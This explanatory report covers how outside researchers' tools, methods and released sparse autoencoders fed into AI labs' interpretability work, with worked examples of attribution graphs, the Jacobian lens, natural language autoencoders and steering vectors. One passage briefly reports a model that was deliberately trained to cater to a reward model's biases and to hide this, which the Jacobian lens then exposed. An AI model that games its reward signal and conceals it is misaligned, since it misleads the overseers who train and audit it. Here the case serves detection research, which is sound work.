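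The site used to rely more on other groups' software to run its models. In January 2026 it used NNsight for Gemma 3, Llama 3.3 70B and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. On 31 August 2026 Lin released interp-engine, a free engine that now runs all of the site's models (*Introducing: interp-engine*, 2026). It adds interpretability functions to vLLM, a program for serving models quickly to many users. Researchers can read or change activations at 34 points, which have the same names in every model from GPT-2 to Gemma 4.

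Lin reports that interp-engine has more than 40 times the throughput of Hugging Face's standard library on DeepSeek V4 Flash, a large open-weight model. It also finished a demonstration that applied the Jacobian lens to the same model about 7 times faster. These are the developer's own benchmarks. Lin's team also compared the engine's outputs with those of other engines on more than 50 models, and published the scripts. The team found several errors in the other engines and helped fix them. Some published results may therefore rest on wrong activations, and it would be useful to know which, but Lin doesn't name the engines.

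On 15 October 2026, Neuronpedia used its blog, *The Residual Stream*, to announce an improved Jacobian lens and a project with the MIT Media Lab. On 9 November, Neuronpedia added 8.6 million neurons from nine models, with 1.3 million explanations from the community.

### Downloads and research that depended on the tools

The available usage figures come from different dates and count different things:

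| Software | Date | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| SAELens | Mid-2024 | 2,577 downloads in a month |
| SAELens | April 2025 | 16,800 downloads in a month |
| SAELens | 1 May 2026 | 18,241 downloads in a week |
| TransformerLens | 3 May 2026 | 19,350 downloads in a week |
| NNsight | Mid-2024 | 2,970 downloads in a month |
| Neuronpedia's code | 14 April 2026 | 794 stars and 98 copies on GitHub |

The earlier SAELens figures are from Ecosyste.ms' *sae-lens* and *pypi.org "sparse-autoencoders" keyword*, and the NNsight figure is from Ecosyste.ms' *nnsight*. The May 2026 figures are from DepScope's *sae-lens* and *transformer-lens*. Ecosyste.ms also recorded the GitHub stars, which are users' bookmarks. SAELens's weekly rate in 2026 comes to about 79,000 a month, roughly 30 times the mid-2024 figure.

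Downloads overstate the number of users, because automated tests download a package each time they run on a fresh machine. The SAELens and TransformerLens figures also overlap, because SAELens needs TransformerLens and usually installs it too. If every SAELens download had included a TransformerLens download, only about 1,100 of TransformerLens's 19,350 downloads would have come from other sources. The real overlap is probably smaller, since some machines already have TransformerLens. Neuronpedia's GitHub figures are a poor guide to how many people visit the website, since most visitors never need the code.

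Research that used the tools is better evidence. The TransformerLens README lists eight papers and posts, including a study by Nanda and others of how a small network learned an algorithm, and a method by Arthur Conmy and others that automates the search for circuits. Nanda is an author of five of the eight, and the list has nothing newer than 2023, so it is neither an independent sample nor a full count. The researchers could have written their own hooks, so TransformerLens probably helped by saving them time, and perhaps by making newcomers more willing to start.

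Hosted models can make a larger difference, since researchers without the hardware can't run a very large model themselves. In November 2025 Neuronpedia added Llama 3.3 70B "by popular demand", just as authors were preparing replies to reviewers at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. The same update, *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b*, describes a preprint by Giuseppe Birardi, who developed an automatic way to group the features in attribution graphs. He checked the simplified graphs with Neuronpedia's scores, so his study depended on the platform in a way that download counts don't measure.

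### Are tools the main outside contribution?

The best argument for this view is that the labs themselves use outsiders' software to reach the public. Three of them released work through Neuronpedia between May 2025 and July 2026:

| Date | Lab | Work on Neuronpedia |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Attribution graphs, from a project that Anthropic fellows led |
| January 2026 | Anthropic | Assistant Axis, which limits a model's drift from its usual character |
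| January 2026 | Google DeepMind | Gemma Scope 2, a collection of SAEs and transcoders |
| April 2026 | OpenAI | A viewer for a model with mostly zero weights |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | Natural language autoencoders |
| June 2026 | Anthropic | HeadVis, a viewer for attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between tokens |
| July 2026 | Anthropic | The Jacobian lens |

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI could all afford to build such pages themselves, but Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) sent readers to a Neuronpedia page to explore the graphs. After the Jacobian lens came out, the site's small team added support for ten more models the same week, Neuronpedia reported on 10 July. Hosting is useful even when a lab publishes its code. For example, the natural language autoencoders work on models with 27 and 70 billion parameters, which few people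 can run at home, but Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, offer every user 120 explanations an hour.

Most of this software, however, spreads ideas that came from the labs. Of the nine releases that Neuronpedia featured on its home page in October 2026, seven came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Anthropic's fellowship programme. The labs also had private equivalents of some outside tools first, such as Garcon before TransformerLens, and Neuronpedia started from OpenAI's data. Because these tools gave outsiders what lab staff already had, their value depends on what outsiders discovered with them. Influence also ran from outsiders to the labs. Anthropic's fellows built the public circuit-tracer on TransformerLens, and since January 2026 it can also use NNsight to work with many more models.

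Lin, Chanin and Hanna of Neuronpedia's own team raised a newer objection in April 2026, writing that building an interpretability tool with an AI model often takes a few dollars and a well-crafted prompt. In March 2025, Anthropic's Claude Code had built an application for Lin from Neuronpedia's components without corrections. He also used AI assistance to build interp-engine. Another patching library adds little if anyone can produce one in an afternoon.

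AI models make code faster to write, but they help less with checking it. Lin's team found errors in other engines that researchers already used, and a quickly generated library might return wrong activations without warning. Its author would still need trusted software to compare it with. GPUs also still cost money, and in June 2026 Neuronpedia was running more than 20 models for anyone to use, according to *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026).

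Free software is also slow to support the largest models. When Goodfire wanted to study Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, it modified an inference server itself and collected the activations it needed in one overnight run. Well-funded outsiders can do this, but a university group would have to wait for someone to host the model.

Tools are therefore probably the outside contribution with the most users. It is harder to say whether they are the most important, because a paper that relied on TransformerLens owes its success partly to the library and partly to the paper's own researchers. The case for ranking tools first was strongest around 2022, when Nanda found little public software. By 2026 several free libraries could run the Dallas experiment, and verified code and access to large models were the scarcer contributions.

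## Outside methods that the lab teams built on

The lab teams have taken ideas as well as software from outside researchers. Here, a lab team *built on* an earlier method if its researchers used it as part of their own method or wrote that they were extending it. A citation alone doesn't count, because researchers also cite rivals and background reading.

A lab can build on an outside method it didn't strictly need, so each case below also covers whether the lab would soon have reached the same step without it.

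### Sparse autoencoders, 2022 to 2023

SAEs are the most disputed case, because outsiders and Anthropic developed them for language models in parallel. The underlying technique, sparse dictionary learning, is much older. Neuroscientists developed it to analyse recordings of neurons, as *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) notes.

In September 2022 Anthropic's *Toy Models of Superposition* listed several possible ways to deal with superposition, including searching for a dictionary with more entries than the model has neurons. That December Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge of Conjecture, an AI safety start-up in London, proposed using sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for this search in an interim report. They tested the idea mainly on artificial data whose true features they had chosen, so they could check whether the SAE recovered them.

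In mid-September 2023 Hoagy Cunningham, Robert Huben, Sharkey and two others published SAEs trained on EleutherAI's small Pythia models. Anthropic published its SAE for a one-layer model about three weeks later.

The outside researchers therefore published first. They also went further in one respect by using their features to explain a computation. According to Hanna and colleagues, the outside researchers switched off the active features one at a time and recorded how much worse the model performed. One of the resulting circuits explained how a model matches parentheses.

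However, Anthropic had described the general plan before Conjecture's report appeared. The two autumn papers came out three weeks apart, which is too little time to collect 100 terabytes of training data and finish a long paper, so neither can have depended on the other's results. It is less clear whether Anthropic's team took anything from Conjecture's report, which had been public for ten months. Two groups that both started from superposition and the older literature could easily have arrived at the same design.

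By the strict test, SAEs were a parallel discovery, because Anthropic would probably have published much the same method that autumn without the outsiders' work. The outsiders added a version for models that anyone could download, and a second group's success made the result more believable. Cunningham later joined Anthropic and co-wrote *Circuit Tracing*.

### From sparse features to attribution graphs

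To learn how a model uses the features that SAEs find, a researcher has to connect them across layers. These connections run through attention, which moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the activation at each token separately. Both add their results to a running total called the residual stream, which later layers take as input.

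In March 2024 Samuel Marks, then in David Bau's group at Northeastern, and five co-authors published a paper on sparse feature circuits, which connect SAE features at many layers. Switching off thousands of features one by one is slow, so they used gradients to estimate the effect of switching off each one. A gradient measures how fast the output changes when a feature's strength changes slightly. Multiplying it by the feature's full strength gives the estimate.

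This estimate can be wrong because MLPs are not linear. Suppose an MLP neuron outputs its input minus 1, or zero if that is negative. A Texas feature supplies an input of 2, so the neuron outputs 1. The gradient at that point is 1, so the estimated effect of removing the feature is 2 × 1 = 2. The true effect is only 1, because the neuron's output can't fall below zero.

Transcoders avoid this problem because they can replace the MLPs. A transcoder's output is a sum of fixed directions, each multiplied by the strength of one feature. In June 2024 Jacob Dunefsky, Philippe Chlenski and Neel Nanda showed how to trace circuits with transcoders. They also held fixed the attention pattern, the weights that determine how much each token takes from each earlier token. With these two changes, the effect of one feature on the input to a later one can be calculated by multiplication.

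Anthropic's attribution graphs clearly build on the work of Dunefsky and his co-authors. Ameisen and colleagues write that the core logic of their graphs is "essentially the same" as in that earlier method, extended to cross-layer transcoders. They name only one other paper, by Xuyang Ge and colleagues at Fudan University, as equally close.

#### How to build an attribution graph

The main change was the cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Models often keep a piece of information alive by amplifying it again at many layers, and a set of ordinary transcoders then shows a separate copy of the feature at each one. A single CLT feature can replace these copies, because it can write to later layers as well as its own. For layer ℓ, with residual stream *x*ℓ, a CLT computes:

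- feature strengths: *a*ℓ = JumpReLU(*E*ℓ · *x*ℓ)
- predicted MLP output: *ŷ*ℓ = *D*₁→ℓ · *a*₁ + *D*₂→ℓ · *a*₂ + … + *D*ℓ→ℓ · *a*ℓ

*E*ℓ is the encoder at layer ℓ, and *D*ₖ→ℓ is the decoder that features at layer *k* use to write to layer ℓ. JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero and leaves larger values unchanged. As with an SAE, training reduces the squared error plus a sparsity penalty, here summed over all layers.

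Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, with up to 10 million and 30 million features. When they replaced the research model's MLPs with the largest CLT, the most likely next token stayed the same for half of the test prompts. That is too inaccurate for studying one answer in detail, so they correct the replacement separately for each prompt. The whole procedure is:

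1. Run the prompt through the original model. Save its attention patterns, the scaling factors it uses to normalise activations, and the output of every MLP.
2. Replace the MLPs with the CLT, hold the saved attention patterns and scaling factors fixed, and add back the difference between each true MLP output and the CLT's prediction. This *local replacement model* gives exactly the original output for this prompt.
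3. Draw a node for every token in the prompt, every active feature at every token, every error that step 2 added back, and the most likely output tokens. Up to ten output tokens go in, enough to cover 95% of the probability.
4. For each feature or output node, work backwards through the network to find the weight *w* that connects it to every earlier node. The edge from node *s* to node *t* is the strength of *s* times this weight, *a*ₛ × *w*.
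5. Remove the nodes and edges that have little influence on the output.
6. Group similar features by hand, and test the story that the graph suggests by changing features in the original model.

Some invented numbers for the Dallas prompt show how steps 4 and 5 work:

| Node | Edges into it | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Texas feature | "Dallas" token 3.0, error 1.0 | 4.0 |
| "Say a capital" feature | "capital" token 2.0 | 2.0 |
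| Output "Austin" | Texas feature 3.0, "say a capital" feature 1.5, "Dallas" token 0.5 | 5.0 |

The Texas feature has a strength of 4.0 and a weight of 0.75 to "Austin", so the edge between them is 3.0. The edges into a node always add up to its total before JumpReLU applies its threshold, so the graph accounts for the whole score.

To prune the graph, the algorithm ignores the signs of the edges and converts the edges entering each node into shares of their total. The Texas feature supplies 3.0 / 5.0 = 0.6 of the score for "Austin". The "Dallas" token supplies 0.1 directly and 0.75 of the Texas feature, so its influence is 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.55. The error's influence is 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15. The algorithm ranks the nodes by influence and keeps the top ones that together account for about 80% of the total. In real graphs this leaves about a tenth of the nodes, which can still be hundreds,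 and one in 500 of the edges. Lindsey and colleagues found shortcuts like the direct edge from "Dallas" to "Austin" in Gemma 2, alongside the route through Texas.

Step 6 is necessary because the replacement could reach the right answer differently from the original model. Ameisen and colleagues tested a graph of how Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36 + 59. The graph showed one path for the approximate size of the sum and another for its last digit. When they reversed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit became 8, as in 9 + 9. Reversing the features for the final 9 gave 91, which doesn't fit the same arithmetic, and they warn against reading too much into the exact numbers.

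In their study of addition, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic also adapted an approach that Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues, an academic group, had used to study neurons. They plotted how each feature responds to pairs of numbers. Nikankin's group had concluded that models add by combining many rough rules, and Anthropic's graphs were broadly consistent with this.

Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph can't show why the model attended to a particular token. For example, Haiku answers B when asked which year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traces this answer to a feature that marks the right option, but doesn't show how the model worked out that 1945 was right.

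#### Did Anthropic need the transcoder work?

Anthropic would probably have developed its method without Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda's paper, only more slowly. Its own 2021 paper on transformer circuits had already held attention patterns fixed, and Ameisen and colleagues note that it discussed an extension to MLPs that is essentially their later approach. Anthropic could also have started from the paper by Ge's group at Fudan, which appeared within weeks of Dunefsky's and combined nearly the same steps. Even without either paper, Anthropic had most of the parts of the method. JumpReLU came from Google DeepMind, and the cross-layer design was Anthropic's own.

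The transcoder paper is also only partly outside work, because Dunefsky and Chlenski wrote it as MATS scholars under Nanda, who was already running Google DeepMind's team. Sparse feature circuits and the Fudan paper are more clearly outside work. Marks's paper included the SAEs' errors as nodes, as Anthropic's graphs later did, but Ameisen and colleagues single out transcoder papers as the work most closely related to their method. Marks later joined Anthropic, where he worked on natural language autoencoders.

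### From the logit lens to the Jacobian lens

A language model chooses its next token by multiplying its last activation by the *unembedding matrix*, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. In 2020 the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist applied this matrix to activations from the middle of GPT-2, and many of the results were sensible guesses at the next word. This method, called the logit lens, needs no training. But it works only if middle layers store information in the same format as the last layer, so it often gives nonsense in early layers, where the formats differ.

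In 2023, Nora Belrose of EleutherAI and several co-authors published the tuned lens. For each layer, they trained a small linear map that converts the activation into the final layer's format before applying the unembedding matrix. The training target was the model's final prediction.

That goal is a problem for researchers who want to see the steps before the answer. For the Dallas prompt, they would like to see "Texas" in the middle layers, but training rewards the map for producing "Austin" as early as possible. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), which introduced the Jacobian lens (J-lens), reports that the tuned lens tends to skip ahead to the output on prompts with an unspoken intermediate step.

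The J-lens also uses one linear map per layer, but calculates it from the model instead of training it. A Jacobian is a table of gradients. Each entry gives the change in one number of the final activation when one number of a middle activation changes slightly. The map for layer ℓ is an average of such tables:

- *J*ℓ = average of ∂*h*(final, *t*′) / ∂*h*(ℓ, *t*), over 1,000 prompts, all tokens *t* and all tokens *t*′ from *t* onwards
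- lens(*h*ℓ) = softmax(*W* · norm(*J*ℓ · *h*ℓ))

Here *h*(ℓ, *t*) is the residual stream at layer ℓ and token *t*, *W* is the unembedding matrix, norm is the model's usual rescaling, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. Because *t*′ includes later tokens, the average covers words the model might produce later as well as the next one. If *J*ℓ is the identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged, the formula becomes the logit lens.

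A small example, which leaves out the rescaling, shows what the map and the averaging each contribute. Suppose each activation has two numbers. In the final layer, the first is the score for "Texas" and the second is the score for "Austin". A middle layer stores them in the opposite order, and its activation is (0, 2).

| Map | Rows of the map | Texas | Austin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | (1, 0), (0, 1) | 0 | 2 |
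| Jacobian from prompt A | (0, 1.2), (1, 0.6) | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Jacobian from prompt B | (0, 0.8), (1, −0.6) | 1.6 | −1.2 |
| J-lens, average of A and B | (0, 1), (1, 0) | 2 | 0 |

The logit lens gives the wrong word. The Jacobian from either prompt finds "Texas", but it also picks up an effect on "Austin" that exists only in that prompt. Averaging the Jacobians cancels these prompt-specific effects and keeps what the activation generally makes the model more likely to say.

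Anthropic tested this mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one experiment, researchers told the model to copy a sentence about a painting while silently working out 3² − 2. The J-lens showed "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones, though the model wrote neither. In another, they asked the model to think of a sport, and "Soccer" appeared in the lens before the model replied. When they swapped the soccer direction in the activations for the rugby direction, the model answered "Rugby". Across fourteen categories, such swaps put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials. As with patching, the swaps are stronger evidence than the lens readings.

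How much the J-lens improves on the logit lens depends on the task. Anthropic trained a model to cater to the known biases of a reward model, a system that scores answers during training, and to hide this. At the start of ordinary replies, the J-lens placed "reward" or "bias" among its top 25 words, while the logit lens produced neither. The two methods agree closely in the last several layers, and the paper calls the logit lens "quite useful in practice". The J-lens can name only single-token concepts, and its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model.

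The J-lens is the clearest case of a lab building on outside work. *Verbalizable Representations* calls it a principled refinement of the logit lens and credits the tuned lens with the idea of one corrective map per layer. The paper also relates the J-lens's averaging to work by Evan Hernandez, then a doctoral student at MIT, and colleagues including Bau, which had shown that an averaged Jacobian can represent a relation. For example, a single map for "plays the instrument" takes the model's representation of Miles Davis to "trumpet". No lab directed Hernandez's work or that of Belrose, who was at EleutherAI, and nostalgebraist, who was writing a blog.

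Anthropic may not have been stuck without these outside methods. Its attribution graphs already relied on Jacobians calculated for single prompts, so averaging them was a short step. The logit lens supplied the goal, which was to read an activation from a middle layer as words. The idea is simple enough that somebody at a lab would probably have tried it eventually, but by 2026 researchers had spent almost six years learning where it worked and failed. From that work, Anthropic's team knew what to fix.

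### Describing activations in words

The lenses return single words. Several groups instead tried to get a full description of an activation by giving it to a language model. In early 2024, a Columbia University team published SelfIE, and a team at Google, with Mor Geva of Tel Aviv University, published Patchscopes. Both methods use a prompt with a placeholder, such as a request to explain the meaning of "X", and replace the activation at the placeholder with the one under study while the model runs. The model then continues the text as if the placeholder meant whatever that activation represents.

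Untrained models are unreliable at answering questions about activations. In LatentQA, published in December 2024, Alexander Pan and two co-authors at Berkeley trained a model to do it. Training required questions with known answers, which they got by controlling the text that produced the activations. If the instructions tell a model to talk like a pirate, for instance, the right answer to "How will the model speak?" is known in advance. In late 2025, Adam Karvonen and colleagues extended this approach with activation oracles, which they trained on a wider mix of tasks.

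Such training works only where researchers can find out what an activation contains, which is exactly what they usually don't know. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, got round this by checking each description against the activation itself. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study:

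- The *verbalizer* receives an activation *h* in place of one token in a fixed prompt and writes a description *z*.
- The *reconstructor* reads only *z* and produces an activation *ĥ*.
- The loss is the average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖², the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one.

A description is good if the reconstructor can recover the activation from it. Suppose *h* is (1, 0) and the verbalizer proposes two descriptions. The reconstructor produces (0.9, 0.1) from "a passage about Texas", an error of 0.02, and (0.3, 0.6) from "a passage about sport", an error of 0.85. The reward is the negative of the error, so reinforcement learning makes the verbalizer more likely to write the first description. At the same time, ordinary training improves the reconstructor on the descriptions it has just received.

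This loss doesn't require *z* to be readable, so the two parts could in principle learn a code that people can't read. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reduce that risk by first training both parts on text summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. They also penalise the verbalizer for drifting too far from its starting point. They report reconstruction quality as the *fraction of variance explained*, which is 1 minus the ratio of the loss to the loss from always guessing the average activation. If guessing the average gives a loss of 0.8 and the NLA gives 0.24, the fraction is 1 − 0.24 / 0.8 = 0.7. Their NLAs scored 0.3 to 0.4 after training on the summaries and 0.6 to 0.8 by the end.

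Anthropic, for example, used an NLA when testing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version sometimes replied in Russian to English prompts. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training examples whose prompts had been translated into English but whose replies had not.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also edited a description to see whether the model's behaviour would change to match. Claude was about to finish a couplet with "rabbit". They changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference to the model's activation. When they added it strongly enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, although the edit worked only about half the time. The descriptions also contain invented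 details, such as a king the text never mentions, so the team looks for themes that recur over several tokens.

Lab staff had taken part in this line of work before NLAs:

| Method | Researchers | Label |
|---|---|---|
| SelfIE, 2024 | Columbia University | Outside |
| Patchscopes, 2024 | Google staff and Geva | Mixed |
| LatentQA, 2024 | Berkeley | Outside |
| Activation oracles, 2025 | Karvonen, with co-authors who included Anthropic staff | Mixed |
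| NLAs, 2026 | Anthropic | Lab |

NLAs pass the strict test only because their verbalizer reads an activation from a placeholder in its prompt, as in the earlier methods. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues otherwise present the earlier work mostly as a contrast, since it needed labelled answers and theirs does not. They name HyperSteer, which turns a written prompt into a steering vector, as the closest precedent for the reconstructor.

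Anthropic didn't depend on outsiders for the placeholder, because Google's Patchscopes came out in the same months as SelfIE. The link to activation oracles is closer, but largely because Kit Fraser-Taliente, Subhash Kantamneni, Euan Ong and Marks worked on both projects. Outsiders' main contribution was probably LatentQA's evidence that training works much better than prompting alone.

NLAs might have appeared without Anthropic. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that, while writing their paper, they learned that another researcher, Chalnev, had independently developed a closely related pair of models, also trained by reinforcement learning to rebuild activations. Anthropic's main additions were training NLAs on its largest models and testing them in real audits.

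### From steering vectors to persona vectors and the Assistant Axis

Steering requires a direction to add to a model's activations, and in 2023 Alex Turner and colleagues found a simple way to compute one. They ran GPT-2 XL on the prompts "Love" and "Hate", subtracted the second prompt's activations from the first's, and added the difference to the model's activations while it wrote about something else. This made the text warmer. The method needs only two prompts and no training, but a single pair of words differs in many ways besides the intended one.

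Nina Rimsky, Turner and others reduced this noise by averaging over many pairs. They gave Llama 2 multiple-choice questions in which one answer showed a behaviour such as flattery and the other didn't. For each question they recorded the activation at the answer letter both ways. The steering vector is the average difference:

- *v* = average activation with the behaviour − average activation without it

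Anthropic's persona vectors, published in 2025, use the same subtraction. A researcher supplies a trait, such as "sycophantic", and a short description. Claude then writes instructions that encourage the trait, instructions that discourage it, and questions to ask with each set. The vector is the average activation over replies that show the trait minus the average over replies that don't. Anthropic's researchers automated the method and found new uses for it. For example, they added the vector for an unwanted trait during further training, so that the vector would supply the trait and the model would learn less of it from bad data.

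The Assistant Axis, from January 2026, compares the model's usual character with several hundred other roles that it can play. The axis is the direction that separates the ordinary assistant from the characters least like it. Chanin and colleagues describe the public demonstration on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, where visitors can compare the normal model with an "activation capped" one. Capping changes an activation only when it has drifted too far from the assistant. Let *v* be the axis with length 1 and *p* the activation's score along it:

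- if *p* is below a limit *L*, add (*L* − *p*) × *v*
- otherwise, change nothing

With a limit of 2, an activation that scores 0.5 has 1.5 × *v* added to it, and one that scores 3 stays the same. Ordinary steering would add the same amount to both, so it would also disturb replies that needed no correction.

The evidence that Anthropic built on the earlier work is that persona vectors use the same procedure, taking a difference of averages and adding it back to the activations. These steps have become routine in other Anthropic research. The J-lens team, for example, obtained a direction for a concept by recording the activation after "Tell me about" the concept and subtracting the average for 100 other concepts.

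The labs were involved in this line of work from early on. Rimsky did her work in MATS under Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who is also a co-author, and she later joined Anthropic. Turner and Monte MacDiarmid, who worked on the 2023 "Love" and "Hate" experiments, went to Google DeepMind and Anthropic respectively. Persona vectors came out of Anthropic's fellowship programme, and the Assistant Axis came out of that programme and MATS, so both are also mixed work by the report's definition. Only Turner's original experiments count as outside work.

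Anthropic could have managed without those experiments. Adding a direction to an activation is an obvious thing to try once researchers believe that concepts are directions, and other academic groups published similar methods in 2023. SAEs would also have given the company directions to steer with, as they did for Golden Gate Claude. But training a dictionary takes a lot of compute, and the dictionary may not contain a feature for the trait a researcher wants. The subtraction method needs only a few hundred model replies to give a direction for any trait that a researcher can describe, and outsiders had shown that it worked before Anthropic published any SAE.

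## Sparse autoencoders and other trained components released to the public

Anyone can apply the logit lens to an open-weight model straight away, but circuit tracing first requires a trained transcoder for every layer. Training such components takes a lot of compute and using them takes very little, so outside researchers benefit whenever somebody publishes the weights of a trained SAE, transcoder or NLA. Some outside researchers have also trained and published their own.

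### What an SAE costs to train and to use

Google DeepMind has given the most detailed account of the compute and storage needed to train SAEs. In August 2024 it released Gemma Scope, a set of SAEs for its open-weight Gemma 2 models. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, report that the set has more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million features, or more than 2,000 SAEs if versions with different sparsity count separately. Training them took over 20% of the compute that OpenAI used to train GPT-3. The team also saved about 20 pebibytes (roughly 22,500 terabytes) of activations.

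Training these SAEs takes a lot of compute, in large part because of the amount of text. The team trained each SAE on 4 to 16 billion tokens. For an SAE with 131,000 features, eight of Google's TPU chips processed a batch of 4,096 tokens in 45 milliseconds. At that speed, 8 billion tokens take about a day, and the team trained SAEs at several sparsity levels for each location. The language model also has to run on all the text first to produce the activations.

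Activations also take up far more space than the text they come from. The joint report's figure of over 130 terabytes, for a billion tokens from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, matches the model's dimensions. To train transcoders, a researcher stores the input and the output of the MLP at each of 16 layers. Each is a list of 2,048 numbers, at 2 bytes per number:

- 16 × 2 × 2,048 × 2 = 131,072 bytes per token

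The token itself is only about 4 bytes of English text.

Google stored its activations because, by the team's calculations, keeping them for 10 to 100 days is usually at least ten times cheaper than recomputing them once. But training a single SAE on Gemma 2 9B without delays required reading more than a gibibyte per second from disk. Most researchers have no such storage, so they generate activations during training and shuffle them in a rolling buffer of a million or more tokens. Lindsey and colleagues found that skipping the shuffling made training less stable but barely changed the final result. EleutherAI's library for training CLTs stores no activations.

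Running a trained SAE takes little compute. The encoder of a 16,384-feature SAE for Gemma 2 2B has 16,384 × 2,304 weights, or about 38 million, while the model has 2.6 billion. Reading the features at one layer therefore adds about 1.5% to the work of running the model. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measured the errors of 44 released SAEs using at most 150,000 activations for each, while Google's shortest training run used 4 billion.

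A hobbyist can train a small SAE on one consumer graphics card. *Sparse Autoencoder for Qwen 3.5 9B* (Kroonen, 2026) describes one for a single layer that took about four hours to train on 50 million tokens of text. Training on less text mainly hurts rare features. A feature that activates once in 10 million tokens would appear about 5 times in Kroonen's text, compared with 800 times in 8 billion tokens.

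### How training methods choose the active features

The main training methods differ in how they decide which features count as active. Suppose an SAE has five features, and its encoder gives them these scores for two tokens:

- token A: 6, 4, 3, 0.4, −1
- token B: 5, 0.6, 0.5, −1, −2

| Method | Kept for A | Kept for B | Introduced for language models by |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 6, 4, 3, 0.4 | 5, 0.6, 0.5 | Cunningham's group and Anthropic, 2023 |
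| TopK, two per token | 6, 4 | 5, 0.6 | OpenAI, 2024 |
| JumpReLU, threshold 0.55 for the second feature and 1 for the others | 6, 4, 3 | 5, 0.6 | Google DeepMind, 2024 |
| BatchTopK, two per token on average | 6, 4, 3 | 5 | Bart Bussmann and others, including Nanda, 2024 |

ReLU keeps every positive score and relies on a sparsity penalty to make weak ones rare, but the penalty also shrinks the strong ones. TopK needs no such penalty, because the researcher sets the number of active features directly. However, it gives every token the same number, so one token can lose a strong feature while another keeps a weak one. BatchTopK takes the highest scores across a whole batch of tokens, so a complicated token can have more features than a simple one. After training, researchers replace the comparison across the batch with a fixed threshold.

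JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each feature. Ordinary training can't adjust these thresholds, because a slight change in one usually leaves the number of active features the same and only occasionally switches a feature on or off. The Google DeepMind researchers therefore estimate a gradient from the scores within a narrow band around the threshold. The width of this band must also be tuned.

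Bussmann, Nanda and others published the Matryoshka SAE in 2025, naming it after Russian nesting dolls. It changes the reconstruction part of the loss and works with any of the methods in the table. The first features in the dictionary must rebuild the activation alone, then a larger group must do so, and so on up to the full dictionary:

- loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*(1,000)‖² + ‖*x* − *x̂*(4,000)‖² + … + sparsity term

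Here *x̂*(*m*) is the reconstruction from the first *m* features, and the group sizes are examples. This addresses the "elephant" problem, where a feature for words beginning with "e" fails to activate on "elephant" because a more specific feature does. The smallest group has room for the general feature but probably not for one specific to "elephant", so the general feature has to cover that word too.

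The labs, or teams that included lab staff, introduced all of these methods except the first, which an outside group and Anthropic developed in parallel. Outsiders contributed more to end-to-end training, which came later. Dan Braun, Sharkey and two colleagues at Apollo Research trained SAEs to preserve the model's predictions as well as its activations, and Adam Karvonen later showed that a short final round of such training was enough. Google DeepMind used this approach on a few of the SAEs in its second release, as McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) report in *Gemma Scope 2*.

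No SAE method is clearly best. Lieberum and colleagues chose JumpReLU because it gave slightly better reconstructions at the same sparsity, but they add that researchers have not agreed on how to measure the quality of an SAE. Alibaba's Qwen team chose TopK for its release in 2026. Reconstruction also depends on the number of active features. Among the 44 SAEs in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, one for layer 6 of Gemma 2 2B used about 38 features per token and left 23% of the variance in the activations unexplained, while another of the same size used about 76 and left 19%.

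### The main public releases

Joseph Bloom published SAEs for every layer of GPT-2 Small in February 2024, half a year before Gemma Scope. EleutherAI released SAEs for Llama 3 8B the same year, along with the library it used to train them, now called sparsify. In October, a team at Fudan University published a much larger set for Llama 3.1 8B, writing in *Llama Scope* (He, Shu et al., 2024) that they wanted to spare other researchers redundant training.

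The table gives the main sets in order of release. All dates are those of the public release.

| Released by | Models | Size | Date | Licence, where known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joseph Bloom | GPT-2 Small | Every layer, about 25,000 features each | February 2024 | – |
| EleutherAI | Llama 3 8B | 131,072 features per layer | 2024 | – |
| Google DeepMind (Gemma Scope) | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, three layers of 27B | Over 400 SAEs, over 30 million features | August 2024 | CC-BY-4.0 |
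| OpenMOSS, Fudan (Llama Scope) | Llama 3.1 8B | 256 SAEs of 32,000 or 128,000 features | October 2024 | Apache 2.0 for the transcoders |
| Goodfire | Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B | One layer each | January 2025 | – |
| Goodfire | DeepSeek-R1 | One layer | April 2025 | – |
| Google DeepMind (Gemma Scope 2) | Gemma 3, from 270M to 27B | SAEs and transcoders for every layer | December 2025 | CC-BY-4.0 |
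| Alibaba (Qwen-Scope) | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | 14 sets, each covering every layer | April 2026 | Qwen's own |
| Anthropic (NLAs) | Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B | One layer each | May 2026 | – |

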